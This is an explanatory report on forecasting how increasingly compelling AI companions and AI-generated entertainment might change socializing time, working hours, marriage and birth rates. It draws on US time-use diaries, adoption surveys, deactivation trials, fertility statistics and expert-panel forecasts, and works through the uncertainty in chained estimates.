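# Forecasting the social effects of increasingly compelling AI leisure and companionship

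## What is being forecast, and how such a forecast is built

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. Some companions are apps built for the purpose, and others are general assistants such as ChatGPT. AI-made entertainment is music, video, stories, games or characters that AI generates wholly or mainly. Both take up time and are improving. The forecasting question is whether, if they keep improving, people will work fewer hours, see less of one another, marry later or less often, and have fewer children.

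A forecasting question has to name a quantity, a group and a date, or nobody can check the answer. For example, how many minutes a day will Americans aged 15 to 24 spend on in-person socializing in 2035, and how many would they have spent if AI companions had stayed as they were in 2026? In-person socializing means time whose main activity is talking or spending time with other people face to face, as reported in time diaries, which are surveys where people list everything they did on one day. For work, the quantity might be weekly hours or the share of people with a job. For family formation, which covers lasting partnerships, marriage and children, it might be the share of people who have married by 30, or the total fertility rate, which is the number of births a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. The choice of group matters as much as the choice of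 quantity, because an effect confined to single men under 30 could barely change national working hours and still have a visible effect on marriages ten years later.

### What people use today

Character.AI is one of the best-known companion apps. Its users chat with characters that play fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors or therapists, including some that users create themselves. The company behind it went into bankruptcy in 2026 and announced in December that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adult users are to keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s do not transfer. Because the service kept running, the bankruptcy is poor evidence that demand fell.

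Much AI companionship comes from general assistants such as ChatGPT. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that ChatGPT made up 36.7% of the systems in use there, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, both companion apps. Those figures describe only one forum, but *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) also reports that people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Anyone who counts only companion apps will therefore undercount AI companions. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it acknowledged that it had already brought the model back once, after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* describes a user named Mimi, who created a companion called Nova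 with GPT-4o and says the model made her fall in love with AI.

In music, AI's share of supply far exceeds its share of listening. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer also excludes the tracks from its recommendations, which partly explains their low share of streams.

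### The chain of estimates

To forecast effects in 2035, a forecaster breaks the question into parts that present evidence can inform. The first is the baseline, which is the path the outcome would take if AI leisure and companionship grew no further. The forecaster then estimates the number of users and the minutes each of them spends, and adds an allowance for better quality, since people give more time to things they enjoy more. The displacement ratio is the number of minutes of an existing activity that people lose for each extra minute on the new one. The last step turns lost minutes into an effect on the outcome. This step is short for socializing, because the lost minutes are themselves the outcome. It is longer for births, since fewer evenings out may mean fewer couples, and fewer couples may mean fewer children, with uncertainty at each stage.

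In an invented town of 1,000 adults, people average 30 minutes of in-person socializing a day, and none of them yet uses an AI companion. The forecaster expects 20% of them to use one daily by 2035. At today's quality, they would use it for 20 minutes a day, but the forecaster expects better quality to raise that by half, to 30 minutes. With a displacement ratio of 0.2, each user loses 6 minutes of socializing, and the other 24 minutes come from television, sleep and other things. The average loss per adult is 0.20 × 20 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.2 minutes a day, or 4% of the baseline.

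| What actually happens | Share using | Minutes at today's quality | Quality multiplier | Displacement ratio | Minutes lost per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as forecast | 20% | 20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| More users | 30% | 20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| More users and better quality | 30% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

In the "More users" row, the forecaster gets every later step right, but the true effect is still 50% larger than the forecast because the early error carries through the multiplication. With a modest error about quality as well, the true effect is double the forecast. The gap between 20% and 30% is realistic. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that experts forecast 30% of US adults will use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public expected 20%.

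Errors in the baseline can be worse. Suppose socializing in the town would have drifted down from 30 minutes to 27 without any AI. A forecaster who assumed a flat baseline would attribute the whole 4.2-minute fall in 2035 to AI, when AI had caused only 1.2 minutes of it. The sum also leaves out spillover, the effect of one person's use on people who do not use the technology. If half of the users' lost minutes were with non-users who found nobody else to see, those non-users lose the time too, and the average loss rises from 1.2 minutes to 1.8.

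Building a forecast from parts can make it more or less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities they did not know, some as a whole and some as parts to multiply together. Using parts helped with very large, very uncertain numbers and often hurt with smaller ones. For the annual number of car accidents, whole estimates were off by a factor of about 93, and estimates built from parts by less than 2. For the annual number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, whole estimates were off by a factor of about 5, and estimates built from parts by about 47. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole and that their errors not all lean the same way, since two overestimates of 20% multiply into one of 44%.

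That condition is hard to meet here. A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will improve will probably get users, minutes and quality wrong in the same direction. The forecaster can reduce this risk by varying all of them together, as in the last row of the table, instead of one at a time. It also helps to compare the product with the effect earlier technologies had on the same outcome.

### Displacement and complement

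Some people expect AI to crowd out other activities because the day has a fixed length. Researchers call this the displacement hypothesis, and they applied it to the internet before AI. *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* divides it into two claims, that solitary entertainment online takes time from socializing offline and that online contact replaces close ties with weak ones. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that a relationship centered on the user's own needs may also make the give and take of a human one feel burdensome. The AI partner also competes for attention, and one participant said that talking to hers made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Displacement can happen even when people don't want company from AI, since someone who asks an assistant for a recipe has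 one less reason to call a relative.

The same reasoning applies to work and births. If an hour at home becomes more enjoyable, some people will choose to work less at the same wage, which economists call a fall in labor supply. Daniel Hess, a researcher who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that AI is more likely to lower births than raise them. He believes contraception, television and smartphones lowered them too. He quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who foresees a "double squeeze" on romance from lost graduate jobs and digital distraction. A forecast should treat these two causes separately. Employment can fall because AI replaces workers such as junior lawyers, or because AI makes evenings at home more attractive and people want to work fewer hours. Employment figures fall in both cases,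 but only the second effect belongs in a forecast about leisure.

Others expect AI to fill time that was empty, or to make human contact easier. Research on online communication has a similar idea, called the stimulation hypothesis. *Online–Offline Social Interaction, Interpersonal Well-Being, and Age Cohort Resilience Among Chinese Adolescents* summarizes it as the claim that online communication strengthens young people's existing friendships. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes several cases involving AI. In a Stanford study, adults with autism practiced conversation with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that carried over to real encounters. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reminds users to contact other people. Assistants that finish chores faster could also free time for friends. Hess himself allows that AI might improve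 matchmaking or, one day, housework.

The disagreement depends largely on what a user would otherwise have done with the time. An 80-year-old widower who talks to a robot on a weekday afternoon may give up an hour of television, which puts his displacement ratio for human contact near zero. If the robot prompts him to phone his daughter, his ratio for all contact, including phone calls, is negative. A student who stays in with an AI partner on a Saturday night may give up a party. Both cases surely exist, so a forecast needs an average ratio, weighted by the number of users of each kind and the time they spend. That average can change as use spreads from one group to another.

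### What different studies can show

Correlation is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is easy to misread. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. At the second survey, people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person. The chatbots may have taken up that time, or people with fewer friends may have turned to chatbots. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* gives the second explanation for social media. Following the same people for a year helps, but here the data on chatbot use and in-person time came from the same follow-up survey, so they don't show which came first. A third factor can also explain a correlation. Births fell after 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, but a deep recession that began that December could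 also explain the fall.

Randomized trials deal with this by assigning people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment or luck. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a deactivation experiment, a trial in which researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time. Of 625 American ChatGPT users, one group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely and saw people in person more often. However, everyone had agreed to quit for $40 a week, and 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the result may not carry over to people attached to an AI partner.

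Trials of this kind usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ on some scale. The drop in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. To use such a figure in the chain, a forecaster has to convert it into minutes or hours, and an effect that looks small in standard deviations can be large in hours. Suppose daily working time has a standard deviation of three hours. An effect of 0.10 is then 18 minutes a day, or an hour and a half over a five-day week. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time, but they designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so they could have missed a change that economists would consider large.

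Marriage and employment figures are usually shares, so it is easy to confuse percentage points with percent. If the share of people who have married by 30 falls from 50% to 45%, it has fallen by five percentage points, or ten percent.

Rollout studies compare places or birth cohorts that a technology reached earlier with those it reached later. If television came to one town years before a similar one, the difference that develops between them before the second town gets it is an estimate of television's effect. The comparison fails if the early town was already changing in some other way, for instance because broadcasters went first to growing cities. Such studies can follow whole communities for decades, which no trial can do. Few of them are possible for AI, because ChatGPT opened to most of the world at once in November 2022, leaving few places that got it late to compare.

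The last difficulty is that an effect measured over two weeks may differ from the effect over ten years. In the deactivation experiment, the gap in social contact widened as the days passed, and loneliness fell more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer. Both patterns may mean that short trials understate long-run effects. But effects could also shrink over time, because novelty fades and some people quit. In the follow-up of Character.AI users, 108 of 439 had stopped using it. One person giving up AI while everyone around them keeps it is also different from a whole generation growing up with it, as friends, employers and customs adjust. Marriages and births take years to respond, so the best available evidence on them comes from the slow spread of older technologies, and a forecaster has to judge how closely AI resembles those technologies.

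## The baseline: time use, marriage and births before widespread AI company

The main source for a baseline of US time use is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau has run for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since January 2003. Births are counted from birth certificates.

### How the American Time Use Survey works

The Census Bureau draws the sample for the American Time Use Survey from households that have just finished the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. It randomly picks one person aged 15 or over from each household and assigns them a day of the week. An interviewer phones the day after and asks what the person did during the 24 hours that ended at 4 a.m. that morning, for how long, where, and who was there. At home, only people in the same room count. Interviewers don't ask about place or company for sleep,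 grooming and sex. They completed about 6,100 interviews in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Half the sample reports on a Saturday or Sunday, so statisticians weight those diaries down to two sevenths of the total.

Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, talking, visiting or hanging out with family and friends is 120101, playing games is 120307, and using a computer for leisure, which includes social media, is 120308. Separate codes record who was with the respondent, such as 54 for a friend and 61 for a co-worker.

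If a woman has two friends over on a Saturday and they eat for an hour, play cards for an hour and talk for half an hour, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) classify only the last half hour as socializing. The meal is coded as eating, and the cards get the same code as a video game played alone. Only the separate codes for who was present record the friends' company for the full two and a half hours. The usual figure for in-person socializing is therefore much smaller than the time people spend together, and it might not change if someone replaced dinners out with evenings alone.

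### What the diaries miss

The lexicon's leisure and telephone categories have no code for AI. A coder would probably file a chat with an AI companion under leisure computer use, along with chat rooms, and an AI-made video under television. The user would appear to be alone, because the question about company is about people in the room. Some users may not mention the chat, and coders have a separate code for activities that respondents refuse to describe.

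The bureau has proposed a partial remedy, a set of AI questions to go with the diary, and asked for comments on it in a July notice in the Federal Register (2026). The plan, as quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), is to ask people for two years from January 2027 whether they have used AI tools and for which tasks. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the White House budget office still had to clear the questions. If the bureau keeps to its usual timetable, the first results will come out in mid-2028, with no earlier year for comparison. The plan does not list companionship as a separate use.

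The diaries can also miss phone use, because interviewers record only the main activity. An hour of television with a phone in hand counts as an hour of television. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that teenagers spend 4.8 hours a day on apps such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. In the 2025 diaries, people aged 15 to 19 spent 1.5 hours a day on games and leisure computer use and another 1.5 hours watching television or video, for a total of 3 hours. Much AI companionship takes the form of short messages through the day, so the diaries could miss a large share of it.

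Samples of young men are also small. Men aged 15 to 24 make up roughly one in twelve Americans aged 15 and over, so a year of interviews yields at most about 500 of their diaries. In the 2025 tables, the bureau withheld several averages for this group, including the time men aged 15 to 19 spent shopping, because they did not meet its publication standards. Estimates of time spent socializing are especially noisy. On any given day about seven in ten people report none, and the rest average nearly two hours. A standard deviation of about 85 minutes would fit that pattern, and the average of 500 diaries would then have a 90% margin of error of about six minutes, compared with just under two minutes for all 6,100 diaries. Researchers can pool several years to shrink the margin, but then they detect changes later.

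Each person also takes part only once. The survey can therefore show that people who play more games socialize less, but it cannot track how a person's time use changes after they start using an AI companion. The bureau advises against using the survey for employment trends and points to the much larger Current Population Survey instead.

### Socializing and screen leisure since 2003

*Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) tracks time use from 2003 to 2024 using 252,808 diaries. Over that period, in-person socializing among people aged 15 and over fell from 40.6 to 31.8 minutes a day, while games and leisure computer use rose from 17.6 to 34.0 minutes. The changes were larger at ages 15 to 24, where socializing fell from 53 to 35 minutes and games and computer use rose from 36 to 67. At ages 25 to 34, when many people marry and have children, games and computer use rose from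 16 to 50 minutes.

Dividing the 8.8 minutes of lost socializing by the 16.4 minutes of extra screen leisure gives 0.54, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much socializing each extra minute of screen leisure displaces. Something else, such as remote work, could lead people both to see fewer friends and to use their computers more. Streaming also counts as television in the diaries, so the 16.4 minutes leave out a good deal of new screen time.

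In 2025, the year covered by the newest release, people spent 35 minutes a day socializing and communicating, down from 41 in 2015. This category includes parties and other social events, which Hudson and Moscoso Boedo left out, so comparing their 2003 figure with the published 2025 figure would understate the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* allows a closer match. It shows about 31 minutes of socializing without social events and about 37 minutes of games and leisure computer use, and both figures continue the earlier trends.

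Average time spent socializing has fallen since 2015 because the share of people who socialize on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Those who did socialize spent about as long on it as before, a little under two hours. Forecasters should therefore ask whether AI will lead people to socialize on fewer days, as well as whether they will spend less time on it when they do.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, the survey has no diaries for September 30 to November 11, 2025, and response rates for the affected sample were low afterward. Diaries from the last seven weeks of the year represent the whole fourth quarter. The bureau cannot say how much this changed the estimates, so a half-minute difference between the 2024 and 2025 estimates means very little.

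In the Harmonised European Time Use Surveys, coordinated by the EU's statistical office, people record their activities in ten-minute slots, usually for one weekday and one weekend day. They can list a second activity alongside the main one, such as checking a phone over dinner. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report comparable shifts in the European data, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But most countries run the survey only about once a decade, too rarely to track the effects of AI.

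### Marriage and births

Marriage was declining long before AI companions. The share of 40-year-old Americans who had never married rose from 6% in 1980 to 25% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center figures that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite. They found that, among Americans aged 25 to 44, the married share fell from 64% in 2003 to 54% in 2024, and the share with no partner rose from 29% to 35%.

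| Series | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| In-person socializing, ages 15 and over | 40.6 minutes a day (2003) | 31.8 (2024) |
| In-person socializing, ages 15 to 24 | 53 minutes a day (2003) | 35 (2024) |
| Games and leisure computer use, ages 15 and over | 17.6 minutes a day (2003) | 34.0 (2024) |
| Married, US ages 25 to 44 | 64% (2003) | 54% (2024) |
| Total fertility rate, United States | 2.12 (2007) | 1.62 (2023) |
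| Total fertility rate, median OECD country | 1.71 (2007) | 1.44 (2023) |

Of the 38 mostly rich countries now in the OECD, 32 had total fertility rates below 2.1 in 2007, and 37 did by 2023. A rate of 2.1 is roughly the level at which a generation replaces itself. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute much of the fall in fertility to digital technology, but the figures hold whether or not that explanation is right.

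Births can fall because fewer people marry or because married couples have fewer children. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about 70% of the fall in children per adult in the United States to fewer marriages and 30% to married couples having fewer children. They cite research finding that in Finland, about 75% of the fall in first births after 2010 came from couples who were already together. If AI companions mainly keep people from finding partners, they would add to the larger cause in the United States but the smaller one in Finland, so an American estimate would need adjusting before being applied to Finland.

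The newest American figures are for 2025. The CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) reports 3,606,400 births and a general fertility rate of 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. That rate was 53.8 in 2024 (Washington Examiner, *US fertility rate hits record low*, 2026) and has fallen by nearly 23% since 2007 (KSL, *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall*, 2026). The website The Gentle Light cites a Wall Street Journal calculation of about 1.57 for the total fertility rate.

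These first figures can change. In April 2025 the CDC reported that the general fertility rate rose 1% in 2024. Three months later, using final birth counts and new population estimates, the CDC's *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025) revised that to a 1% fall. The latest drop, from 53.8 to 53.1, is smaller than that revision.

As Fortune (2026) points out, most babies born in 2025 were conceived in 2024, and many of their parents had met years before. AI companions have therefore had very little effect on current birth rates, which makes those rates a fairly clean baseline. Marriages in 2035 will be different, because Americans who turn 30 that year turned 18 in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and will have had chatbots available for their whole adult lives.

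### Two baselines for 2035

The simplest baseline for socializing is no change from 2024, which would keep people aged 15 and over at 31.8 minutes a day in 2035. Another baseline extends the trend. Socializing fell by 8.8 minutes a day between 2003 and 2024, or 0.42 minutes a year, and at that pace it would reach 27.2 minutes a day in 2035.

The gap of nearly 5 minutes is almost four times the 1.2 minutes that the average adult in the invented town lost to AI, and about twice the loss in the town's worst case. Choosing the wrong baseline could therefore hide a real AI effect. For people aged 15 to 24, the same calculation gives a gap of more than 9 minutes.

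| Assumption about 2024 to 2035 | Minutes a day in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No further change | 31.8 |
| Same loss in minutes each year as in 2003–2024 | 27.2 |
| Same percentage loss each year as in 2003–2024 | 28.0 |
| As in the second row, but 2 minutes of the past loss were a one-time pandemic effect | 28.2 |

The pandemic may have caused a one-time, permanent drop in socializing. Time at home followed a similar pattern. Deseret News (2024), drawing on a New York Times article, reports that the share of work done at home rose slowly from 13% to 17% between 2003 and 2019, then reached 29% in 2022. A straight line through both periods would treat that jump as part of a yearly trend.

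Time spent socializing fell from about 45 minutes 20 years ago, in Pandey's figures, to 41 in 2015 and 35 in 2025. That is a drop of 4 minutes in the first decade and 6 in the second, so the pandemic might account for about 2 extra minutes. Socializing was already falling by about 0.4 minutes a year before the pandemic and ChatGPT, which is nearly the same pace as over the whole period.

Time spent socializing may stop falling because the causes of the decline may have run their course. If smartphones drove it, most of their spread is over, since they had reached 86% of people in North America by 2023, according to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo. Young people's socializing also has less room to fall, since they socialized 12 minutes more than the average person in 2003 but only 3 minutes more by 2024. But people can keep changing their habits long after they buy a phone, and the decline has not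 yet visibly slowed.

The population's age mix has little effect on average socializing time, because older and younger adults socialize for similar amounts of time. In 2025, people aged 65 to 74 averaged 33 minutes in the wider series and those aged 25 to 34 averaged 35. Age mix matters more for other outcomes. People aged 15 to 19 spend about six times as long on games and computers as people aged 55 to 64, so an aging population would lower that average even if habits at each age stayed the same. The general fertility rate also shifts when the share of women aged 15 to 44 who are in their late twenties changes. The total fertility rate avoids this problem because it weights every age equally.

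Recent diaries may already reflect some effect of AI. If chatbots contributed to the decline in 2023 and 2024, a forecaster who extends that decline to 2035 builds future AI growth into the baseline and attributes too little of the change to AI. The baseline should therefore take its starting level, including whatever effect AI had by 2026, from the newest data, and its slope from the years before chatbots. At the 2005–2015 pace of 0.4 minutes a year, the 2035 figure is about 27 minutes.

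On this evidence, a declining baseline of 27 to 28 minutes is the better default, with the flat line as the upper end of the range. Fertility is harder to forecast because the projection depends mostly on the starting year. The US rate fell by 0.5 births per woman between 2007 and 2023, and continuing at that pace gives about 1.25 in 2035. But 2007 came during a recovery in rich countries' birth rates, after two decades in which the OECD median had been roughly stable. A trend that starts in 1990 would fall much more slowly, so a forecaster has to decide whether the break after 2007 was a one-time drop or the start of a long decline.

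It will take several years of data to tell whether time spent socializing is flat or declining. In 2025 the flat and declining lines were less than half a minute apart, far inside the survey's margin of error. By 2029 they will be about 2 minutes apart, just outside the margin for a single year, and the bureau will probably publish that year's diaries in mid-2030.

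## How many people use AI for company, and for how long

The next two numbers in the chain are the share of people who use an AI companion and the minutes a day they spend with it. Published estimates of the share for 2025 and 2026 range from 4% of American adults to nearly 80% of young adults in the United States and Britain. Both figures could be right, because the pollsters asked different people about different things.

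### Why the surveys disagree

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Of those users, 8% said they use one for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, which is 4% and 10% of all adults. Seeking emotional support is more common among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

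Three months later, a survey for Elon University in North Carolina put the share of AI companion users at 27%. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults who use the internet, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The survey counted people as companion users if they had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement, personal advice, company when lonely and romantic chat. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that about 66% of these users had used AI to entertain themselves, the most common purpose, while 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Since 20% of 27% is about 5%, the two surveys roughly agree on how many people want company from AI. The other companion users, about 22% of respondents,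 used it for something else.

Differences in how surveys define companionship do not explain every gap between their results. A July 2025 AP-NORC poll found that 16% of US adults had used AI for companionship and that 6% did so at least once a day. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that AP-NORC let people decide for themselves what companionship meant. Pew did the same, yet only 4% told Pew that they ever use chatbots this way. Pew's figure may be lower because it asked only people who had already said they use a chatbot, or because it offered emotional support as a separate answer.

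Careless answers also distort a poll more when the behavior it measures is rare. Suppose 4% of adults use AI for company, and 5% of respondents tick "yes" without reading the question. The poll will then show almost 9%. Careless answers may have inflated the results in Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), where 35% of 1,000 adults said they had used such an app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some of Verasight's respondents probably also counted ChatGPT as a companion app, since only 3% of adults told Pew that they use Character.AI.

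Surveys of teenagers differ even more. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Pew asked the same age group about particular uses of AI. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% said they use it for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A teenager who once chatted briefly with a fictional character would count in the 72% but probably not in the 12%. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey included children as young as 9. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion. This figure can't be compared with the 2025 one because it combines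 chatbots and companions.

The largest international survey of young people, conducted by Gallup with more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Christian youth organization Young Life found a similar share of companion users, just over a third, in 11 countries (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*). Neither figure is a good guide to the United States, because only 20% of young Americans, Canadians and Britons in Gallup's survey used AI daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy.

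Some people who already have a partner also use AI for romance. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were seriously dating, engaged or married. About 15% regularly chatted with an AI that simulates a committed romantic partner. The same article cites a Gallup finding that 10% of all Americans aged 18 to 28 do something similar at least once a month. Among the partnered users, 69% said it was important that their partner not learn the full extent of it. Some may also hide it from pollsters, so surveys can undercount this use as well as overcount it.

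| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses one for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Murphy and colleagues (AP-NORC) | US adults, July 2025 | Uses AI for companionship every day | 6% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US internet users aged 18 and over, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in six months | 27% |
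| Verasight | US adults, May 2026 | Has ever used a companion app | 35% |
| Silberling (Pew) | US teenagers, published February 2026 | Uses AI for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US ages 13 to 17, 2025 | Has ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Gault (Gallup) | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries, published November 2026 | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Institute for Family Studies | US ages 18 to 30 with a partner | Regularly chats with a simulated romantic partner | 15% |
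| Axios | US and UK ages 18 to 34 | Any experience of chatbots for companionship | Nearly 80% |

The chain requires the number of daily users, which most of these surveys did not measure. AP-NORC's 6% is one estimate for American adults, and Pew's data suggest a lower one. About half of chatbot users told Pew that they open one every day. If the same is true of people who use chatbots for company, about 2% of adults do so daily. The true share could be higher, since people who want company may use chatbots more than others do. A starting range of 2% to 6% therefore fits the evidence better than any single figure.

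### Logs, minutes and how many people stay

Usage logs show what people did, so they don't depend on memory or on what respondents think companionship means. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic. About 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games or role-play. Anthropic reported a similar result for its assistant, Claude, in June 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, it found that just under 3% of conversations had an emotional or psychological motive.

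These are shares of messages or conversations, whereas surveys count people, so the shares are easy to misread. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The 1.9% about relationships or personal reflection works out to about one message per user every two weeks. But if 5% of users sent all of those messages, each of them sent about ten a week. A small share of messages can therefore still mean regular use by millions of people.

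Logs also miss some companionship. A widower who chats about football for company would be counted under sport. The ChatGPT study excluded users who reported being under 18, and it could not cover companion apps, where conversations tend to be longer.

There is little good public data on how much time people spend with AI companions. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Character.AI users spent an average of 93 minutes a day in the app in September 2024, according to *The Washington Post*. Such estimates usually cover only people who opened the app that day, so they describe its keener users. Users of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, interact with it about 50 times a day, according to its maker, as quoted by Axios. If each interaction lasted half a minute, that would be 25 minutes a day.

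Most people who use AI for company use it much less. Only 36% of the companion users in Elon's survey opened a chatbot every day for any purpose. *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (The Star, 2025) reports that eight in ten teenagers in Common Sense Media's first survey spent significantly more time with real friends than with AI companions. Averages can hide uneven use. Suppose 90% of daily users spend 10 minutes a day and 10% spend 90 minutes. The average is 18 minutes, close to the 20 assumed for the invented town, but the heavy users account for half of the total time. Forecasters should therefore estimate the number of heavy users as well as the total number of users.

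In the yearlong follow-up of Character.AI users, about 75% of those the researchers reached a second time were still using the app. But they reached only 37% of the original respondents, and those who quit were probably harder to reach. The share who stayed is somewhere between 28%, if everyone the researchers lost had stopped, and 75%. Few people have used AI for company for very long. In Elon's survey, only 17% of companion users said the relationship had lasted three years or more. In the same survey, 36% said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters.

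### What the expert panel expects

The AI Index forecasts for 2040 quoted in the first section, 30% from experts and 20% from the public, come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month. The institute asked what share of US adults will report using AI for companionship at least once a day by January 1 of 2028, 2031 and 2041.

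Murphy and colleagues report median expert forecasts of 10% for the first date, 15% for the second and 30% for the third. Experts disagreed widely about the last figure. A quarter expected less than 16%, a quarter more than 40%, and a tenth more than 60%. The typical expert was also unsure, giving a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 15% and the same chance that it would be above 45%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, gave similar answers.

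The institute will settle the question with a national poll taken in the 12 months before each date, or run its own if there is none. Under the rules, the poll can ask about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", but the 6% baseline comes from a question about companionship alone. In Pew's survey, using AI for emotional support was two and a half times as common as using it for companionship. A poll with the broader wording could therefore show a large rise even if nobody had changed their habits.

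Panelists who expected high use pointed to loneliness, improvements in AI memory and personalization, and the spread of assistants into cars, kitchens and glasses. Some also expected young users' habits to become mainstream. Those who expected low use thought that most people would find an AI's company unfulfilling, or that stigma and regulation would limit use.

The panel has been much too cautious about mathematics. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, and the public's median forecast was 50%. Models had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

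Better models make better companions, which is a reason to raise the companionship forecast a little. But it doesn't follow that the forecast is too low, because how many people want an AI's company also depends on the people themselves. The first date for checking the forecast is still more than a year away.

### The adoption curve and its ceiling

New products often spread slowly at first, faster as people see others using them, and slowly again once most of those who want the product have it. Forecasters commonly describe this S shape with the logistic curve:

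A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of people using the product at time t, and K is the ceiling that the share approaches. The speed of growth is set by r, and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the ratio of current users to people who will eventually use the product but don't yet, A / (K − A), grows by the same percentage every year.

The curve has three unknowns, so three points are just enough to determine it. The panel's points are 6% in mid-2025, 15% at the end of 2030 and 30% at the end of 2040. The curve through them has a ceiling of about 33%, a speed of 0.24 and a midpoint in late 2031. It gives 9.5% for the end of 2027, close to the panel's forecast of 10%, which was not used in the fit. The medians therefore imply that the share of adults who use AI for companionship daily will level off at about a third. However, the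 panel was not asked for a ceiling, and the medians at different dates may come from different people.

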